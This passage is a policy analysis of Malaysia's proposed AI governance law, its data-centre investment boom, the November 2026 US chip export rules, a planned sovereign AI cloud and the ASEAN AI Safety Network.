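The change was smaller than it sounds. His February speech was mostly about accountability and risk management, which are still in the proposals. Malay Mail (2026) reported that his deputy, Wilson Ugak Kumbong, had already said in January that existing laws would deal with AI's harmful effects while the new act governed the systems. In June Gobind called this a "two-pronged approach". The National Cyber Security Agency is also drafting a Cybercrime Bill with offences for malicious deepfakes. Still, Gobind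 had presented the AI bill as a way to combat deepfakes since July 2025, and anyone who heard only that would expect it to get fake videos taken down, which it would not do.

The law could still affect what chatbots say. If breaking any written law counts as a harm, a chatbot that might give a seditious answer creates a risk of harm, because Malaysia has a Sedition Act. The chatbot's developer would have a strong reason to filter political answers, even though nobody had regulated the output "directly".

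A reason to define the fourth harm so broadly is that it would then cover copyright infringement, which contravenes a written law. Anwar told Parliament in February that AI companies must not infringe creators' rights when they train on copyrighted work, according to The Sun Daily's *AI Governance Bill to prioritise ethics, accountability* (2026). But the drafters could cover copyright by naming it. Limiting the fourth harm to laws that protect people's safety, property and rights would keep most of the benefit and reduce the danger to free speech.

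### Objections

Lawyers have mostly commented on the bill's breadth. Baker McKenzie calls it a "significantly broad and deep net". On a literal reading, a navigation app is high risk if it might send a driver the wrong way down a one-way street, since that breaks a traffic law. The test of likelihood and severity should exclude such cases, but the proposals have no tier between high risk and no foreseeable material harm. The definition of an incident is also broad, since it includes any "weakness" that could cause harm. A severity threshold for reports would help, because software has many weaknesses and a regulator that receives a report about each one will miss the serious ones.

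Access Partnership, a consultancy that sells advice on such rules, warns that compliance could be onerous and that the law could impose duties on foreign companies whose products reach Malaysia. Covering foreign companies is justified because otherwise a company could avoid the law by moving its servers to Singapore, while its Malaysian competitors would still have to pay for compliance.

The consultancy's worry about sectoral leads is stronger, because a company that sells the same software to banks and hospitals could face two sets of obligations. *Malaysia's Advancing AI Governance* (2026), from the National University of Singapore, describes the tension between central oversight and sector-level rules as productive, and sector regulators know things that a central office doesn't. Malaysia's current sector-based approach is also fragmented, as NAIO acknowledges. A common baseline should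 reduce the inconsistency as long as the authority can overrule a sectoral lead that departs from it.

Others want a tougher bill. Fong Choong Fook, a cybersecurity expert, called for impact assessments and independent audits in The Star's *AI Bill to iron out usage* (2026). Wilson said in February that the bill would include audits, according to Media Selangor's *AI Governance Bill mandates risk management, accountability* (2026). Baker McKenzie's list of duties for high-risk AI includes risk assessment but no independent audit, without which companies would largely be checking their own work. Neither law firm mentions fines or a deadline for reporting incidents.

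The civil society group Sinar Project argued before the consultation that Malaysia's broad ethical principles urgently needed "operational assurances". In *Leading Regional AI Governance* (2025), it also asked for access to information and wider public participation. The high-risk duties partly meet the request for assurances. On participation, the ministry can point to NAIO's seven working groups, whose 170 experts include people from civil society, but three weeks is a short time for a volunteer group to respond to a proposal this broad. Sinar's request for access to information applies to the record of incidents, which researchers and parents could also use if the authority published it with personal details removed.

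### When will Parliament see it?

The ministry's accounts of the bill's progress have been hard to reconcile. In July 2025 Gobind said in a written reply that the ministry was refining a draft. In October the ministry said it was still forming a task force to oversee the drafting. In November The Star's *Bill to regulate AI risks nearly complete, says Gobind* reported that the drafting was almost done. Three months later The Sun Daily described the bill as in the "early drafting stage".

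The Sun Daily's description fits later events. MyDIGITAL's *Request for Proposal (RFP)* invited consultants to bid by 14 April 2026 for work that included finding gaps in existing laws and helping to prepare the draft bill. In July Access Partnership still called the bill "pre-drafting". Probably only the policy framework was nearly complete in November 2025, and Gobind should have made that clear.

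His target date for the AI law has moved less than these descriptions suggest. In October 2025 he was aiming for late 2026. By September 2026, according to The Star, the target was the third quarter of that year or, at the latest, the first quarter of 2027. The third quarter ended without the law, and the ministry was still drafting it in late October.

A delay of a few months would matter mainly if an early election were called, because a bill that has not passed lapses when Parliament dissolves. The next government would then have to decide whether to start again. That gives Gobind a reason to hurry. The Dewan Rakyat passed his Cyber Security Bill in two days, but passing the AI bill that quickly would leave MPs almost no time to settle what counts as harm.

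## What has he sought from data-centre investors and from ASEAN?

Gobind wants foreign companies to build AI infrastructure in Malaysia, and he wants the governments of Southeast Asia to cooperate on AI safety. He has little power to bring about either. Other ministries, the states and the US government make most decisions about data centres. ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, acts only when its members agree.

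In October 2025 Gobind said Malaysia wanted to become an "AI Nation by 2030" with "investments that drive real economic impact", according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia and WEF Drive ASEAN’s Next Leap in AI Governance* (2025). Most of the money is going into data centres, so they are the main test of whether the investments have that impact.

### How big is the boom?

Malaysia approved RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion) of data-centre and cloud investment across 86 projects in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). That was 35% of all approved investment. In all of 2021, it approved RM1.25 billion, or 0.4% (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*).

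Approvals may have slowed before the US tightened its chip rules in November. Teoh puts approvals at RM95.8 billion for the first half of 2026, an average of about RM48 billion a quarter, which leaves about RM28 billion for the third quarter. However, a single large project can change a quarter's total.

The RM123.5 billion is also planned investment, not money that has already arrived. Foreign investors won approval for RM150.8 billion of projects across all sectors in the first nine months of 2025, according to a 2025 media release from the Malaysian Investment Development Authority (MIDA). Net foreign direct investment for the whole year was RM65.9 billion, according to the Department of Statistics Malaysia's *STATISTICS OF FOREIGN DIRECT INVESTMENT (FDI) IN MALAYSIA* (2026). The net figure can be lower even if investors keep their promises, because they spend the money over several years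 and the figure subtracts what they take out.

The capacity figures differ even more. Teoh puts Malaysia's data-centre capacity at about 1.4 gigawatts (GW). The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in November 2026 that the country's 117 data centres had a combined maximum demand of about 23.5 GW, nearly 17 times as much. The 117 are approved projects, some running and some under construction, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

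Most of that 23.5 GW will probably never be used. The energy ministry expects the whole country to need 22.5 GW in 2027, with data centres taking 11% of it, according to The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050* (2026). The ministry expects data centres to need 21% of 49.8 GW in 2050, or about 10.5 GW, which is still less than half of the maximum. The research firm Arizton puts the pipeline for all of Southeast Asia at only 6 GW, according to Stan's *Southeast Asia data centre investment to hit $35bn by 2031* (2026). A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that one reason for the difference is that operators try to lock in the price by signing up for more electricity than they need, since the profit can exceed the penalty for not using it.

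Johor, the state next to Singapore, is the centre of the data-centre boom. The research firm BMI estimates that demand from Johor's data centres equals 6% of Peninsular Malaysia's electricity supply in 2026 and could reach 18% by 2031, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia data center boom to strain electricity supply* (2026). Comparing the 6% with the energy ministry's figure of 11% for all data centres in 2027 suggests that Johor has roughly half or more of the operating capacity.

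### What does Malaysia gain?

Data centres create few jobs for their cost. The human resources minister, R Ramanan, told Parliament in October 2026 that jobs were not proportional to the investment announced, because much of the money goes on equipment, electrical infrastructure and cooling. He said most of the jobs were high-value and needed specialised skills, but did not say how many there would be, according to Malaysiakini's *Number of data centre jobs not proportional to announced investment value* (2026).

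Importing the equipment also reduces how much a data centre adds to economic growth. Suppose a company spends RM10 billion on a data centre in Johor, including RM7 billion on imported servers. The servers add RM7 billion to Malaysia's investment figures and RM7 billion to its imports, so the purchase itself adds nothing to national output. Malaysia gains from the other RM3 billion to the extent that it goes to local companies, and later from wages, taxes and electricity sales.

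Critics have therefore asked about local suppliers. Charles Santiago, a former MP, challenged the previous trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, over how much of the value Malaysia was capturing, according to Malaysiakini's *How much value is M'sia capturing via data centres' spillover effect* (2026). Hussin's *Ledakan pusat data perlu cipta lebih banyak nilai tempatan* (2026) proposes measuring the skills, companies and supply chains that the investment creates in Malaysia, which is a better test than capacity. The government could publish these results for each large project, starting with the operator's spending with Malaysian firms.

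Data centres are putting pressure on Johor's electricity supply. BMI expects growth in Johor's electricity demand to exceed 90% of the net increase in Peninsular Malaysia's generation by 2031. Grid connections may run short before generating capacity does. Tenaga Nasional, the main power utility, plans RM43 billion of upgrades, but large grid projects take five to ten years and developers want to open data centres much sooner. By 2035 data centres could use about 40% of Johor's electricity, according to a Wood Mackenzie forecast in Hsiao (2026), *Johor's power grid faces mounting strain as data centre pipeline expands*.

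Data centres also use water for cooling, and residents have started to object. Jim and Azhar (2026) reported in *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data center build-out* that protests over a complex at Johor's southern tip were the first of their kind in Malaysia. The burden on communities has become a political issue in Selangor, Gobind's political home state.

The government has responded sensibly. According to BMI, new data centres must show that they have their own power and water supplies before they connect to the grid. In November 2026 the government also announced a separate wholesale electricity market for large users, to protect supply for households and factories. If that market makes data centres pay the full cost of the grid they need, it will answer much of the objection about electricity. Gobind runs neither policy and has few other powers in this area.

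| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Approving and promoting investment | MIDA, under the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) |
| Permits to send advanced US chips out of Malaysia | MITI |
| Electricity supply and grid connections | The energy ministry, the energy regulator and Tenaga Nasional |
| Land and planning permission | State governments and local councils |
| Licences to bring advanced US chips into Malaysia | The US Department of Commerce |

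The states use their powers. For example, by November 2024 a Johor committee had rejected nearly 30% of the data-centre applications it had received. Gobind's ministry promotes the digital economy and sets data protection rules, which may help to attract investors, but it can't provide the substations that data centres need.

### The fight over chips

The US has barred Chinese companies from importing its most advanced AI chips since 2022. Many companies got around this by renting computing power abroad. A company in Shanghai can train a model on Nvidia chips in Johor without bringing the chips into China, and this was generally legal until November 2026. Industry sources told Teoh that about half of Malaysia's data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market.

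Smuggling is a separate problem. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to send advanced AI chips of US origin out of the country. But it requires no licence to import them, and data centres don't have to disclose who their customers are. An inspector may therefore have no record that a missing chip was ever in a data centre.

The weakness became obvious in November 2026. US and Singaporean authorities were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China, which the company denies. On 12 November Johari said that Malaysia had no plans to investigate Megaspeed's local unit, Speedmatrix, and that he could not see which law would apply if Speedmatrix had bought the chips for its own use, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). A week later Malaysia was investigating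 the unit, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

By then the US had acted. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November, and it affects Malaysia in two ways:

- Sending advanced AI chips to Malaysia now requires a US licence, as it does for Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with a US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the required reports are made.
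- A data centre anywhere needs a licence if it uses such chips to supply a "significant" volume of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

A data centre that already had such customers has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions. Recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media and shopping sites, are exempt. Johor's data centres can therefore keep running a Chinese video app's feed, but they would need permission to train that company's next large AI model if the training used a significant amount of computing.

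On 24 November the US blacklisted Megaspeed and six related entities, three of them listed under Malaysia. MITI told MIDA to warn data-centre operators not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services.

The rules have already hurt investment. Even before the US published its rule, bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled and that they expected delays of up to six months. A source in Shanghai told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia might never be built. He had an interest in the sector and gave no calculation, but his estimate is plausible if Chinese customers account for half of demand. Wen (2026) reports in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* that American lawmakers are also trying to add more export controls to the annual defence bill.

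On 1 December, Anwar told Parliament that Malaysia would accept a US condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the US, but would reject similar limits on companies from China or elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). His response to the new US rule is less clear than it first seems, because chips made in Malaysia are mostly a separate matter. The new rule covers American chips imported for data centres, and the US can enforce it without Malaysia's agreement by blocking their export.

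On the same day, Johari said Malaysia could not enforce the US rules without records of who had bought the chips, and he asked Washington for the importers' names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). The request is reasonable, but Malaysia could also collect the names itself. Johari is considering a law that would require anyone planning a data centre to disclose its operator, its location and its number of advanced chips. Malaysia should pass it, because the resulting register would help to catch smugglers, and the future AI regulator could use it to see who in Malaysia has enough computing power to train a large model. Gobind should ask for access to the register.

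He has otherwise had a peripheral role in this dispute. On 6 December Anwar called the curbs quite worrying but under control for now, and assigned Johari and Amir Hamzah Azizan, the second finance minister, to assess them, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026).

### The sovereign AI cloud

Gobind has spoken of AI safety as a matter of national sovereignty, and the chip dispute shows how much Malaysia depends on decisions made elsewhere. The sovereign AI cloud is meant to reduce that dependence. If a Malaysian hospital stores its records in an American company's data centre in Johor, US law allows American authorities to order the company to hand them over, even though the records are in Malaysia. A cloud under Malaysian control would avoid this.

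The new US rule strengthens the case for a sovereign cloud but also makes it harder to build. Google can bring Nvidia chips into its own Malaysian data centres without a licence if it meets the reporting requirements, while a Malaysian company building the sovereign cloud would have to apply for a licence. The government could ask an American company to run the cloud instead, but the cloud would then be much less sovereign. A third option, using Chinese chips, is politically difficult. In May 2025 a deputy communications minister announced a national AI project using Huawei chips, and MITI quickly said it was not a government project.

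The cloud will also be small. Its RM2 billion budget (about US$490 million) is roughly a thirtieth of the US$15 billion that Google plans to spend in Malaysia over two years. The budget is enough for sensitive government work, but far too little to replace foreign providers across the economy.

It therefore makes sense to match the control to the risk. There is a strong case for keeping patient records and police files on a sovereign cloud, while bus timetables can be stored anywhere. Gobind's 2024 data protection amendments take a similar approach to personal data that companies send abroad. The old law relied on a list of approved countries, but no minister ever issued one. A company may now send data to any country whose law is substantially similar to Malaysia's or which protects the data at least as well. This is more flexible than requiring all data to stay in Malaysia, but it relies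 on companies to judge foreign laws honestly.

### How ASEAN makes AI policy

ASEAN has eleven members, including Timor-Leste, which joined in October 2025. It decides by consultation and consensus, so firm opposition from one government usually stops a proposal. It has no regulator that could fine a company for unsafe AI.

ASEAN's AI policy so far is voluntary. Its digital ministers endorsed the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024 and an expanded guide for generative AI in January 2025. Governments as different as Singapore's and Laos's could accept the guides partly because neither required anything of them.

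Malaysia chaired ASEAN in 2025. In January, ASEAN's digital ministers met in Bangkok and endorsed Malaysia's project for an ASEAN AI Safety Network. Gobind's ministry then led a feasibility study and consulted the other members. In August it hosted officials and companies at the two-day ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit in Kuala Lumpur. The event publicised the project but could not adopt it on ASEAN's behalf. ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration establishing the network at their own summit in Kuala Lumpur in October, according to MyDIGITAL's *MALAYSIA CHAMPIONS THE ASEAN AI SAFETY NETWORK TO ADVANCE AI SAFETY* (2025).

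Nine months from ministers' endorsement to leaders' declaration is quick for ASEAN, and Gobind's ministry deserves much of the credit.

ASEAN's Digital Economy Framework Agreement was the more powerful agreement that year, but economic ministers, not Gobind, lead the talks, with MITI representing Malaysia. The agreement, under negotiation since 2023, would set binding rules on matters such as digital trade and the movement of data across borders. In October 2025, the ministers announced that they had substantially concluded the negotiations, and they planned to sign the agreement in 2026. It also provides for cooperation on AI, but its binding force will matter most for trade.

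### What can the AI Safety Network do?

The network is meant to support ASEAN's senior digital officials and its working group on AI governance. Its functions are to train officials, promote safety research, help members adopt AI safely and bring governments together with companies and universities. It is open to all ASEAN members, and Malaysia expects outside governments and international organisations to take part as partners.

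These functions don't include inspecting companies or ordering anyone to withdraw an unsafe system. Malaysia hopes to host a permanent secretariat, but the ministry's announcement gives no budget, staff numbers or opening date, and it describes the network as not yet "formally operational". A year later there was little public evidence of joint tests or other practical work. The secretariat matters because ASEAN's chair changes every year, and a network without permanent staff depends on each new chair's interest. The Philippines took over in 2026 with its own priorities.

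Gobind called the network a "defining step forward" that would turn shared principles into "concrete action". Cathy Li of the World Economic Forum, which co-hosted an event promoting the network, said the region had a chance to shape global AI standards but needed a shared governance framework to do it. Her condition deserves attention because the Forum is a partner in the project and has reason to praise it. By that standard, the declaration was a start, but Gobind's description was premature.

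Two of Malaysia's neighbours illustrate the difficulty. Vietnam passed an AI law in December 2025 that took effect on 1 March 2026. The law sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk, places the heaviest duties on high-risk systems, and gives systems already in use extra time to comply. Singapore has no general AI law, though it does legislate on narrow problems, such as deepfakes of election candidates. It relies instead on voluntary frameworks, the first published in 2019, and on AI Verify, a toolkit companies can use to test their own systems.

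Suppose a company sells the same medical chatbot in Vietnam, Singapore and Malaysia. Vietnam may require it to prove that the chatbot meets legal standards before hospitals use it. Singapore's general AI frameworks only recommend testing, though its health regulator may have rules for medical products. Malaysia's rules will depend on what Parliament does with Gobind's bill. The company could end up testing the chatbot three times in different ways, and a smaller ASEAN country with no testers would have to rely on the company's own claims.

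ASEAN is very unlikely to agree on one law, but the network doesn't need one. Member states could agree on how to test the chatbot, so that Vietnam could require the test, Singapore could recommend it and Laos could read the results. Testing in regional languages is a good place to begin, because developers test most thoroughly in English, and a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Khmer. In late 2024 Singapore showed that this kind of work is possible by organising an exercise in which people from nine Asian countries, including Malaysia, tested language models for cultural bias in English and regional languages.
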